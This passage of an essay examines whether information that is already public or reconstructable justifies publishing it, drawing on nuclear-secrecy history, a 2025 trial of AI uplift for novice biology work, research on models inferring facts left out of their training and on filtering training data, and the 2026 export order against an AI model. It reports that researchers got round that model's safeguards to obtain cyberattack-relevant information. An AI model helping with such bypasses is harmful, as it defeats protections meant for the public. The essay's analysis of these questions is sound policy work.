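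The case still can't show what effect an American publication would have had. News that purer graphite was good enough might have led German engineers to look for cleaner raw material, or confirmed that they could not afford it. The reanalysis makes the second outcome more likely and makes graphite a poor example of secrecy defeating a weapons programme.

### A silence that somebody noticed

Withholding papers can also reveal information. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, co-discovered a new form of uranium fission, and the *Physical Review* published a report of the work in 1940. No American response followed. According to a *New York Review of Books* review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, Flyorov also noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project, and in April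 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one.

In the formula's terms, the silence could have raised the Soviet Union's chance of trying while lowering its scientists' chance of success. The size of the first effect is unknown. Soviet intelligence had also obtained the British government's Maud report, which said an atomic bomb was feasible, so Stalin might have acted without Flyorov's letter.

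In that episode, papers on an entire subject also stopped appearing in a country that had published many of them. A reader would probably not notice that one paper was missing from a field that produces thousands, unless the authors had already talked about it in public, as Ron Fouchier had in Malta.

### Three physicists and a library

The Nth Country Experiment, which began in spring 1964 at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, is the best direct test of whether experts can derive a weapon design from open sources. Officials wanted to know what an unspecified additional country, the "Nth country", could achieve without secrets. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records, from which government censors removed large sections.

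Livermore gave the task to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left in 1966. None of them knew how to design a bomb. They could use only unclassified publications, though the laboratory ran calculations for them on its computers. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing. James Frank, the weapon designer who edited the report, explained that this prevented leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". William Parsons had suspected the Pennsylvania physicists of learning from such reactions.

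The experiment was supposed to last a year and took three. By the end of 1966 the physicists had put about three person-years into a detailed design for an atomic bomb. Dobson recalled that Frank eventually told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. They had chosen the harder of two types, partly because it was more interesting, and believed they could have finished the other much sooner. So people like them could probably design a bomb in less than three years.

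This strongly supports the claim that a competent expert could derive an atomic bomb design, but Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory selected its staff strictly, and he put all three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had an enormous advantage over the wartime designers, because they knew that a bomb was possible. They did not try to design a hydrogen bomb, and wrote that they saw no way to produce a credible design for one without test explosions. The experiment therefore does little to support a defence of Morland's article.

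Nobody built the design or produced material for it. The report estimated that plants to produce the plutonium would cost a country about $60 million at 1960s prices, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff, which makes the three physicists' salaries trivial by comparison. If making the plutonium takes more than three years, a government can finish its own design in that time, so a published one would hardly bring its first bomb forward. A published design would be more useful to a group that stole or bought its material and had no physicists of this quality.

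The physicists also recorded what they took to be possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the open literature, so even this carefully isolated test may have let in some classified information. The Department of Energy still withholds their bibliography and everything they wrote about the open publications they used, although every item in the bibliography was unclassified. Officials evidently think that knowing which publications to read would save a bomb designer a good deal of work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that information scattered across public sources is as useful as the same information collected in one publication.

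### Skills that no document contains

Frank told officials he briefed that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that understanding was much harder to transfer. Sociologists call the missing part tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and a written description does not convey. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols and copy impersonally.

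In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections of their work. They concluded that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. If all the designers retired without training successors, the weapons would in an important sense have been "uninvented", even if the documents survived. A later government that wanted the bomb would be closer to reinventing it than copying it.

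If this is right, a publication helps readers less than its content suggests, because many of them cannot use what they read. The importance of tacit knowledge also weakens the claim that a competent expert could derive the rest, since an expert in the relevant physics may lack the necessary practical experience.

Such historical evidence can show that skill mattered, but not how much. Designers have some reason to describe their own judgement as irreplaceable, and the Nth Country physicists produced a paper design without learning from any of them. Tacit knowledge is also only one obstacle among many. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, gives a partial list of what a country needs besides the will to build a bomb, including the nuclear material, specialists, money, and institutions that can manage a very large project. A study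 of past programmes cannot easily separate the effect of missing skills from the effects of other shortages.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

A randomised trial can separate such effects, because the two groups differ only in the help they receive. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models helped beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block some biological questions.

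For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to four hours a day in a well-equipped laboratory, attempting five tasks that together imitate building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had no instructor or written procedures, so they had to work out what to do and which supplies to request.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet but no AI (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

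So few people finished that the main result cannot rule out a fairly large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

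The same analysis estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, that ratio would add about two percentage points to each beginner's chance. The increase would be negligible for one person but could matter if thousands tried.

The trial measured the uplift from an AI model, not from a publication. It still bears on the claim about scattered parts, because the internet group could freely read almost everything published about these standard techniques, and more than nine in ten did not finish. Some may have failed to find or recognise the right information, while others may have found it but lacked the manual skill. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that demonstrations convey some of what text cannot. Cell culture turned out easier than expected, although specialists had thought people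 learned it from a mentor.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The beginners had four hours of training in using AI, did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The companies have since replaced the mid-2025 models used in the trial with much more capable ones. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better placed to notice when a model is wrong.

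The results were very different for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. The models often did even better alone, so the beginners were not getting all the help the models could give. The two studies suggest that AI became very good at supplying and explaining information before it could help beginners much with laboratory work. A publication that supplies only information may also be of limited help to beginners in the laboratory.

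### Can a language model join the pieces?

A developer might try to keep a dangerous fact out of a language model by removing every document that states it from the model's training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can still work out a fact from the documents that remain. In one experiment, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further training on the distances between real cities and five places labelled only with numbers. None of the training documents stated where the numbered places were. Afterwards, the model could often identify one of them as Paris, name its country, and answer questions about what people eat there, without writing out any reasoning.

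The researchers found the same ability in four other tasks, such as working out a mathematical function from examples of its results. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but performance was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated structures.

These puzzles were much tidier than a real body of literature. The model was trained on about 5,000 statements about each hidden city, all of them relevant, and its earlier training had already covered Paris extensively. It only had to work out which city the label referred to. Inferring a fact that appears nowhere in the training data, from a few hints among millions of unrelated documents, would be much harder. A competing paper, *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024), argues that models have limited ability to infer new knowledge from their training.

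Later results are mixed. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o used facts it had learned about fictitious chatbots to infer which of them had produced sample texts. This worked for some behaviours but not others, and a smaller version of the model showed no sign of the ability. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews research on models that know two facts separately but often fail to answer a question that requires both. Sometimes a model retrieves the linking fact internally but does not use it.

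*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tested whether a private fact could be reconstructed from messages that did not state it. The messages came from teams of AI agents, some of which held private information. The researchers confirmed no reconstructions in 2,954 single channels, 3,195 pairs of channels and 172,949 pairs of agents. If the single-channel cases were independent, a true rate above about 0.1% would be unlikely. But this result is weak evidence about whether facts of nature can be reconstructed. A physicist can sometimes derive a missing result from physical laws, whereas a private detail may not follow from the surrounding conversation.

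Many of these experiments test what a model can infer from its training alone, without writing out its reasoning. Someone trying to reconstruct a design would also let the model search, take notes and reason step by step, so failures in these experiments don't show the limit of what an AI system can assemble.

Other researchers have measured how well removing material from training data works. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained from scratch after documents on topics that stand in for biological threats were filtered out. Filtering whole documents can miss short passages inside longer ones, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models learn effectively from such passages. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and trained models to do badly on medical text while learning everything else. With a small model, restoring the missing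 knowledge took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

That figure resembles lead time, because it measures how much work it takes to undo the restriction. It comes from medical knowledge in a model far smaller than the leading ones, and nobody knows whether it would hold for weapons. It also doesn't cover a user who already has the relevant documents and pastes them into the conversation. A filtered model may understand those documents less well than an ordinary one, but it doesn't have to infer the information they contain.

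## When does the defence succeed as an argument, and when does it fail?

A publisher who proves that material is already available has shown that restricting it would achieve less than officials hope. Restriction may still be justified, because preventing a small part of a terrible harm can be worth greater sacrifices than preventing most of a minor one.

Availability is not always the publisher's real reason for publishing. Judge Warren quoted Howard Morland's view that if the information in his article was not already public, it should be. Morland could consistently believe both that the information was public and that it should be, but proving that it wasn't public would not have changed his mind about publishing.

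### A restraint that prevents nothing

The simplest argument for the defence is that every restraint does some harm, and it does no good if everyone who might misuse the text can get it elsewhere. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), considered this argument for many kinds of text that can help criminals, from bomb manuals to newspaper reports that name a witness. He reasoned that one more copy of a widely available work gives little help to a criminal, who would otherwise use a different copy. He applied the same reasoning to his own article, which prints the addresses of some web pages containing such text, and explained in a note that anyone could find them with a quick search.

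Volokh also gave a good reason to doubt the argument. Someone building a bomb wants to survive making it, so they have to decide which instructions to trust. A well-known magazine or organisation can check its instructions, and its readers can warn one another about mistakes. If the law stops reputable publishers from printing instructions, copies will remain, but readers will have less reason to trust them. Volokh expected organised criminals to get reliable instructions anyway, but thought some small-time offenders would use worse ones or give up.

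Reputable publishers are the easiest to deter. After Paladin stopped selling its murder manual, people who did not fear a lawsuit posted it for free. Volokh easily found several copies and thought the lawsuit had made the book more available. He also thought most would-be criminals would make the small effort needed to find such a text. Judge Lasnik assumed the opposite about gun files, and neither had measured it. Volokh is probably right about people who have already decided to commit a crime, and Lasnik about people who would do so only if it were easy.

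Delay can also help, even if everyone eventually gets the material. A few years without a new nuclear power are valuable in themselves. For other hazards, such as a flaw in widely used software, delay helps mainly if someone uses it to fix the problem. A government that asks for a delay should therefore be able to explain what the delay would achieve.

### Officials whom nobody can check

Another argument for publishing is that officials classify too much and judges can't easily tell when they have. In 2010 the Defense Department objected to *Operation Dark Heart*, a memoir of the Afghan war by Anthony Shaffer, a former military intelligence officer. According to Inventaire's wiki page on the book, the department bought the first printing of 9,500 copies for $47,300 and destroyed it. The publisher then issued an edition with 433 passages blacked out.

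As many as 100 uncensored advance copies were already in circulation, according to Federal News Network's *Secrets in plain sight in censored book's reprint* (2010), so readers could compare the two versions. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) did so and thought most of the cuts supported the most sceptical view of how officials classify information. Aftergood (2013) reported that the department had since decided many of the cuts were no longer necessary. Inventaire puts the number of those cuts at 198, or nearly half of the total.

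Some of those passages may have been sensitive in 2010 and harmless by 2013, and officials still stood by the other 235. Facts about intelligence work may also be easier to overclassify than a weapon design, because scientists can assess how useful a design would be to an enemy. But the case shows that an official's confident objection is weak evidence by itself.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's explanation that officials gain status and power from access to secrets. Bostrom also outlined, without endorsing it, a policy of having outsiders help decide which research to promote, on the ground that scholars are very likely to favour their own fields. Both biases are reasons to have an independent reviewer, but not to trust the publisher instead of officials.

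Secrecy can also hide errors and bad policy. Volokh pointed out that citizens need to know how an attack might work before they can judge whether civil defences are adequate or whether the sale of certain laboratory equipment should be legal. He cited a 2001 paper on a modified mousepox virus as an example. The paper alerted governments to a threat they needed to address, but also made that threat worse.

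This argument is awkward to combine with the reconstructability defence. If citizens need the publication because they don't have the information, the publisher can't also say that everyone has it. The publisher can reply that the facts are available to anyone who searches hard, and that most citizens will not. But then collecting and explaining the facts may help a hostile reader for the same reason it helps a citizen.

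### Attention and confirmation

Bostrom classified information hazards in two ways, by how the information passes to someone and by what kind of harm follows. Three of his six ways of passing on information matter most here:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs.
- An attention hazard comes from drawing someone's notice to a particularly powerful possibility, even if it is already known.

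The other three concern examples that people imitate, what an action reveals about the person who takes it, and vivid presentation. The most relevant category in the second classification is "enemy hazard", the risk that an enemy becomes stronger by obtaining information. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these hazards were, so his typology helps identify a risk but not weigh it.

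The reconstructability defence works best against a claimed data hazard. If a blueprint is already in print, another copy may add nothing. The defence works less well against an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm can choose among countless methods, and an article that singles out an effective one can save them much of the search. Bostrom called it a mistake to suppose that discussing an idea can do no further harm once the idea is public.

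Suppression can also backfire by drawing attention to the material. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression leads an adversary to suspect that an idea is valuable. He said a ban had made *Spycatcher* a bestseller, though he found the book rather dull. The Federation of American Scientists said the same had happened to Shaffer's memoir, which would otherwise have interested mainly specialists. One uncensored copy sold for more than $2,000. But sales figures mostly reflect curious readers and give little indication of whether any dangerous reader learned something.

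Whether suppression draws more attention than publication depends on how prominent each would be. A lawsuit against an obscure author will probably attract far more readers than the author could have, but a quiet request about a front-page article will not. The publisher has some control over this, because a private request becomes news only if someone talks about it. A publisher who announces the request and then argues that the publicity has made restraint pointless is relying on publicity they helped create.

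Restraining a publication can also confirm that its contents are accurate. Officials could confuse readers by objecting to false designs as well as true ones, but they would then have to swear in court that harmless mistakes were dangerous. They therefore often have to choose between staying silent and confirming that the material is accurate. Silence is better when the material is already nearly public, because the confirmation may then be the most useful thing an enemy could still learn.

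### When each release excuses the next

The defence depends on comparing a publication with what is already available. If reviewers reset that baseline for each new publication, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody approved. Suppose ten publications each raise a group's chance of building a weapon by two percentage points, and a reviewer stops only publications that would add more than five. The reviewer approves all ten, which raises the group's chance by twenty points.

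A similar problem arises when six authors each publish one of the six pieces a design needs. The first five can each say correctly that their piece is useless alone, and the sixth can say correctly that most of the design was already in print, but together they have published the whole design.

A defender of the sixth author can reply that stopping one publication won't retrieve the other five. A judge considering a single order is right to reason this way, because the judge can change only what happens next. But this reasoning doesn't excuse the sixth author if the last piece makes the design usable, since that piece then provides nearly all the uplift.

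People who make rules for a whole field can consider all six publications together. They could measure each release against what was public on a fixed date, or set a limit on the total increase in risk. The same choice of baseline arises in policies that judge AI models by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond existing models and sources. But if the date stays fixed, rule-makers will eventually hold an author responsible for information that everyone has had for years.

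Better tools can also make old publications more dangerous. Bostrom worried that the genetic sequences of several deadly viruses were already public while machines for making DNA were becoming better and more widely available. A reviewer who approves a publication based on what readers can do today cannot withdraw it when readers can do more.

Under tort law, someone can be liable for a harm even if another cause would have been enough to produce it. Volokh noted that if several sources each reveal the location of an illegal copy, each can be liable for the resulting harm, even if readers would have learned the location from the others. This rule is sensible for assigning blame, but it doesn't show that silencing one source would have prevented the harm.

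Restrictions can accumulate as well. Volokh feared that judges who had upheld a ban on bomb-making instructions would find it hard to strike down a ban on drug-making instructions. They might then uphold bans on explaining how to break into computers, and eventually on explaining how people evade taxes, because each new ban would look like a small extension of the last. A rule against judging each release separately should therefore apply to restrictions too.

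### Can officials cut only the secret part?

Severance removes the non-public part of a text and lets the author print the rest. It seems to meet both sides' aims, because the author can still make an argument and the government keeps its secret. Warren thought his order did this. The editors disagreed because they wanted to show readers that there was nothing magical about the secret, and they could hardly do that without describing it.

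The flu papers posed a different problem, because health officials needed the same details that might help someone misuse the research. American courts usually require a restriction on the content of speech to be "narrowly tailored" to an important purpose, but Volokh found that they had used the phrase in two ways. The stricter reading forbids a restriction that substantially interferes with legitimate uses of the text, while the looser one allows it if there is no other way to prevent the harmful uses. Cutting the methods from a flu paper would fail the stricter reading but might pass the looser one, so whether the cut is justified depends on which reading a court applies.

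Even when the secret is separable, a cut can reveal it in several ways. Most obviously, readers can compare the cut text with an uncut copy. Readers of both versions of Shaffer's memoir could see exactly what officials wanted to hide, and the Federation published the censored and uncensored indexes side by side. Without an uncut copy, readers can still infer where to look from the position and length of a gap. According to one affidavit in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic secret was in the first two passages that the government wanted removed, so even a list of the proposed cuts was a guide to it.

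A larger cut hides more but also removes more harmless text. If officials take out a single sentence, a reader can concentrate on that point, but if they take out the whole chapter, the reader learns only that something in it mattered. Officials may therefore make the secret easier to find when they satisfy a judge who wants the smallest possible cut.

An author can avoid this problem by rewriting the passage before anyone else has seen it, which leaves no blank space and no earlier version to compare. Duane Sewell's offer to help rewrite Morland's article might have worked this way, but drafts had already gone to reviewers. Severance works best when officials and the author agree on it early, the sensitive part is small, and the intended readers don't need that part.

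### Who has to prove that the material is public?

American law generally requires a government seeking a prior restraint to justify it. There is still a practical case for making the publisher prove that the material is already available. The author knows which sources the article came from, while officials would have to show that no source anywhere contains the same content. A government with that burden could almost never win, because nobody can search every library.

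The publisher may have equally serious difficulties, and can't reasonably be expected to prove that something is public when the government can make the proof secret. According to EBSCO, after a researcher found the weapons reports at Los Alamos, the government reclassified them and closed the library.

Dividing the burden of proof would be fairer, because each side would have to prove what it is better placed to know. The publisher would first have to name the earlier sources and say which part of the content each one contains. The government would then have to show that these sources do not give the readers it fears the same help as the publication. The judge would also need to hear from an independent expert, because a judge who can't follow the physics may side with the more famous physicist. Morland recalled that Warren had cited Hans Bethe's affidavit and noted Bethe's prominence, but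 the weapon designer Ray Kidder disagreed with Bethe.

When a publisher claims that the parts are already scattered across public sources, a test would be more informative than another affidavit. A court could give those sources to competent people who had not seen the disputed text and ask what they could work out in a fixed time. Their success would support the publisher, but failure would prove less, because a foreign government could assign more people for longer. The test would also have to be secret, so the public could not check it.

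The parties also need to know how strong the proof must be. Let s be the chance that the material is not yet available, B the expected harm that a restraint would prevent if it is not, and C the cost of the restraint. The restraint is worth its cost if

s × B > C, which is the same as s > C/B.

If B is twenty times C, the government needs only a 5% chance that the material is still secret. If B is a million times C, a one-in-a-million chance is enough, and the publisher would have to prove availability almost beyond question. A court that accepts a very high estimate of the harm has therefore nearly decided the question of availability, so the government should have to support its estimate of B with evidence.

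### Does a small chance of catastrophe justify restraint?

Warren's "disparity of risk" argument was that wrongly silencing The Progressive would infringe its rights, while wrongly letting it publish could lead to annihilation. The magazine acknowledged that press freedom was not absolute, so the parties disagreed about where the limits lay. Warren was right that the size and permanence of a possible harm matter.

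His comparison leaves out how likely the catastrophe was and how much the injunction would reduce that likelihood. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people. If an injunction against an article lowers the chance of that war by one in a thousand, it saves 100,000 lives on average. If it lowers the chance by one in 100 million, it saves one. Volokh thought a few extra deaths, on top of the roughly 17,000 homicides in the United States each year, were acceptable for the sake of free speech. On that view, only the first injunction would be easy to justify.

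Some people would give a catastrophe more weight than its expected number of deaths implies. Bostrom argued that risks to humanity's whole future can deserve substantial concern even if they are very unlikely and remote, because so much is at stake. But people could act on that concern by funding defences or watching for danger, and Bostrom did not conclude that governments should suppress every text that adds to such a risk. He suggested that the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry might itself be an information hazard. Norms of truth-seeking are fragile, and convenient exceptions may weaken them.

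The argument also has to account for the ways restraint could make a catastrophe more likely. A lawsuit may draw attention to the idea or confirm it. Volokh added that secrecy may hinder people working on defences more than it hinders attackers. When the estimated effect is as small as one in 100 million, officials can't tell whether restraint would raise or lower the risk. The argument can therefore justify restraint only when there is good reason to think that restraint makes the catastrophe less likely overall; otherwise, it would also justify suppressing ordinary physics textbooks.

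Volokh proposed a different limit, based on the size of the harm. He would generally protect published texts with lawful uses, even if they might help someone commit murder, but not texts that could contribute to extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack that kills tens of thousands of people at once. A murder manual or a computer file for making a pistol would fall below that threshold. He wanted judges to state the threshold openly, because they could extend a vaguer reason to less dangerous subjects.

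He tentatively left the probability of an attack out of his test because he thought judges could not estimate it usefully. This makes the test easier to apply, but a text could then qualify even if hardly anyone would ever want to use it. Availability still matters because his exception covers only speech that "substantially facilitates" crime, so a judge would, in effect, ask how much the text helps someone who attempts one.

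That is a better question than the one Warren asked, but answering it does not clearly lead to his conclusion. Volokh doubted that Morland's article had seriously endangered national security. Only advanced countries have the industry to build a hydrogen bomb, and he thought their scientists could probably work out the design themselves. If he was right, the restraint protected very little, even though the weapon was far above his threshold.

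The best part of Warren's argument is that publication is irreversible, but this supports a short restraint better than an indefinite one. Waiting is useful while someone is collecting evidence that could change the decision. After that, the restraint still burdens the publisher, but the court learns nothing more. A court could therefore accept weaker evidence for a two-week delay than for a six-month one, and let the restraint expire unless the government had strengthened its case.

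### When each claim holds

The claim that the content has already been published in full holds if the readers the government fears can find the earlier text and have reason to trust it. The claim is weaker if the author is an insider whose word would confirm the content, or if the author draws those readers' attention to something they had overlooked.

The defence that the content is already published in scattered parts succeeds if the readers the government fears could find and combine those parts without much difficulty. It fails if finding and combining them is most of the work, or if the publication supplies a missing part that makes the others usable.

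The argument that a competent expert could derive a result is a good defence if everyone able to use the result could also derive it or hire someone who can. A hydrogen bomb design may meet this condition, because a country that could build the bomb would probably have suitable physicists. Finished software or a file for making a gun is much less likely to meet it, because many people can use these without being able to produce them.

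The argument that others will soon find the same material anyway succeeds if withholding it would do more harm than the expected delay would do good. If others are expected to take ten years, the argument is a poor defence against a request to wait six months while someone prepares a vaccine.

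## What have governments done so far to restrict AI models and research?

A government that wants to stop a dangerous AI capability from spreading can restrict four different things:

- A paper describing a method. Its readers still have to write the program, collect the data and pay for the computing.
- Source code, which saves readers the programming but usually not the data or the computing.
- Model weights, the numbers that a trained AI model consists of. Anyone with enough hardware can run them and train the safeguards out of them, and nobody can recall the copies.
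- Access to a running model. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send it requests and receive answers.

Most government action so far has concerned model weights and access. American export rules already exclude published information, which includes most openly posted papers and code.

### Marginal risk

In July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department reported on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It assessed how much risk these models add beyond that of existing models and other sources. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights then or to rule out restricting them later, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence.

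This test makes availability part of the government's assessment, so a developer doesn't have to raise it as a defence. But total risk can rise gradually if officials reset the baseline with each release.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to much of the world. It exempted published weights, as well as the weights of closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones. The second exemption was a form of the reconstructability defence, because a developer could export its weights without a licence once somebody else had published better ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, described the control on weights as still existing but unenforced.

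AI companies have used similar reasoning in their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, reasoning that the company would add little extra risk. Such clauses are reasonable for one company considering its own effect, but they let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else.

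### Where American policy on open weights stands

The Trump administration favours open weights. In late November 2026 a White House official told Reuters that its policy had long been "strong support" for them, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that in August the administration exempted open-weight models from a new programme of voluntary safety tests. But the same month, the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026).

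Officials are more worried about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and popular with American companies. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a proposal to make companies disclose on their websites that they use these models. Two Republican committee chairs in the House want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using them. Both proposals address the use of Chinese models and would not stop an American developer from publishing weights.

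The exemption of open models from testing is hard to defend because nobody can recall their weights after release, so a test beforehand is the last chance to find a problem. The better argument for it is that the leading open models are less capable than the leading closed ones, so they add less risk. That argument would fail if an open model caught up. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that people familiar with the programme told American media that officials might test such a model in that case.

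Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects that a sufficiently capable open-weight model could help people use publicly available information to develop biological weapons. On this view, the wide availability of the information is part of the danger, because the model can assemble it. Amodei and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who campaigns for open weights, both have commercial reasons for their positions, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones.

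### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most powerful model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5, the public version, was the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against dangerous requests.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The order applied both in the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

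Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had obtained information from Fable that could be used in cyberattacks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026). The researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that he had refused. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, as quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

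In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, in testimony reported by S&P Global (2026). He said officials had relied on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the department's AI testing centre does such work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before the order, but that its findings had little influence on the decision. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that the law did not require them to.

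### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Sending a letter is faster than making a public rule, but nobody outside the government can comment on the reasons beforehand.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one provision cited in the order covers military-intelligence uses by people or organisations from certain countries, including China and Russia. The order, however, covered foreign nationals from every country and named no such use. Lutnick also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

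More basically, a developer may not export anything by answering a user's question. Export law covers releasing technology or source code to a foreigner, but someone who uses Fable never sees its weights or code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology alone did not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

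The government has some reasonable replies. Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology. A foreign laboratory could also acquire some of a model's capability without access to its weights, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer might count as technology if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item. That theory could support a control on dangerous answers, but it doesn't easily support an order that also stopped foreigners from using Fable for harmless tasks such as translating a letter.

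Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which examined the letter's text, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the use of export law as unprecedented.

On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued, arguing among other things that access to a model is not a release of its technology. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

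### Anthropic's version of the defence

Anthropic responded to the order the same day, saying the bypass had revealed a few minor software flaws. It said the flaws were already known and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

Anthropic later tested this and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including one of OpenAI's, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration.

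These arguments resemble the reconstructability defence. The claim that the flaws were already known is close to the claim that the content was already published, although a software company can know about a flaw when the public does not. The argument about rival models is a version of the claim that a competent expert could derive the content, with another AI model as the expert.

Anthropic had other models attempt the task, which made its evidence better in that respect than most of what The Progressive offered in 1979. The magazine's witnesses mainly gave opinions about what a physicist could work out. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result and did not report how much guidance each model received. A tester who already knows where a flaw is can steer a weaker model towards it.

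The success of Kimi K2.7, one of the eight rivals, is stronger evidence for the defence than the success of any closed model. Kimi models, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, are open-weight. If people can already download a model that does the same thing, an order against Anthropic cannot take that ability away from them. By contrast, OpenAI could switch off its model, also one of the eight, or the government could order it to.

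Even so, Anthropic tested only what the Amazon researchers had obtained, while the order covered everything the two models could do. The publisher of a magazine article can name an earlier source for each part because the text is fixed. Nobody can list in advance everything a model might reveal, since its answers depend on what users ask, so a few answers that rivals can reproduce are weak evidence about the rest.

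Anthropic said that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable, found and exploited software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Its case for Fable therefore depended mainly on the safeguards, and it used the availability argument only for the one place where they had failed. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a bypass that worked across a wide range of dangerous tasks, though the company admitted that somebody would probably find one eventually.

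### What a service allows that a publication does not

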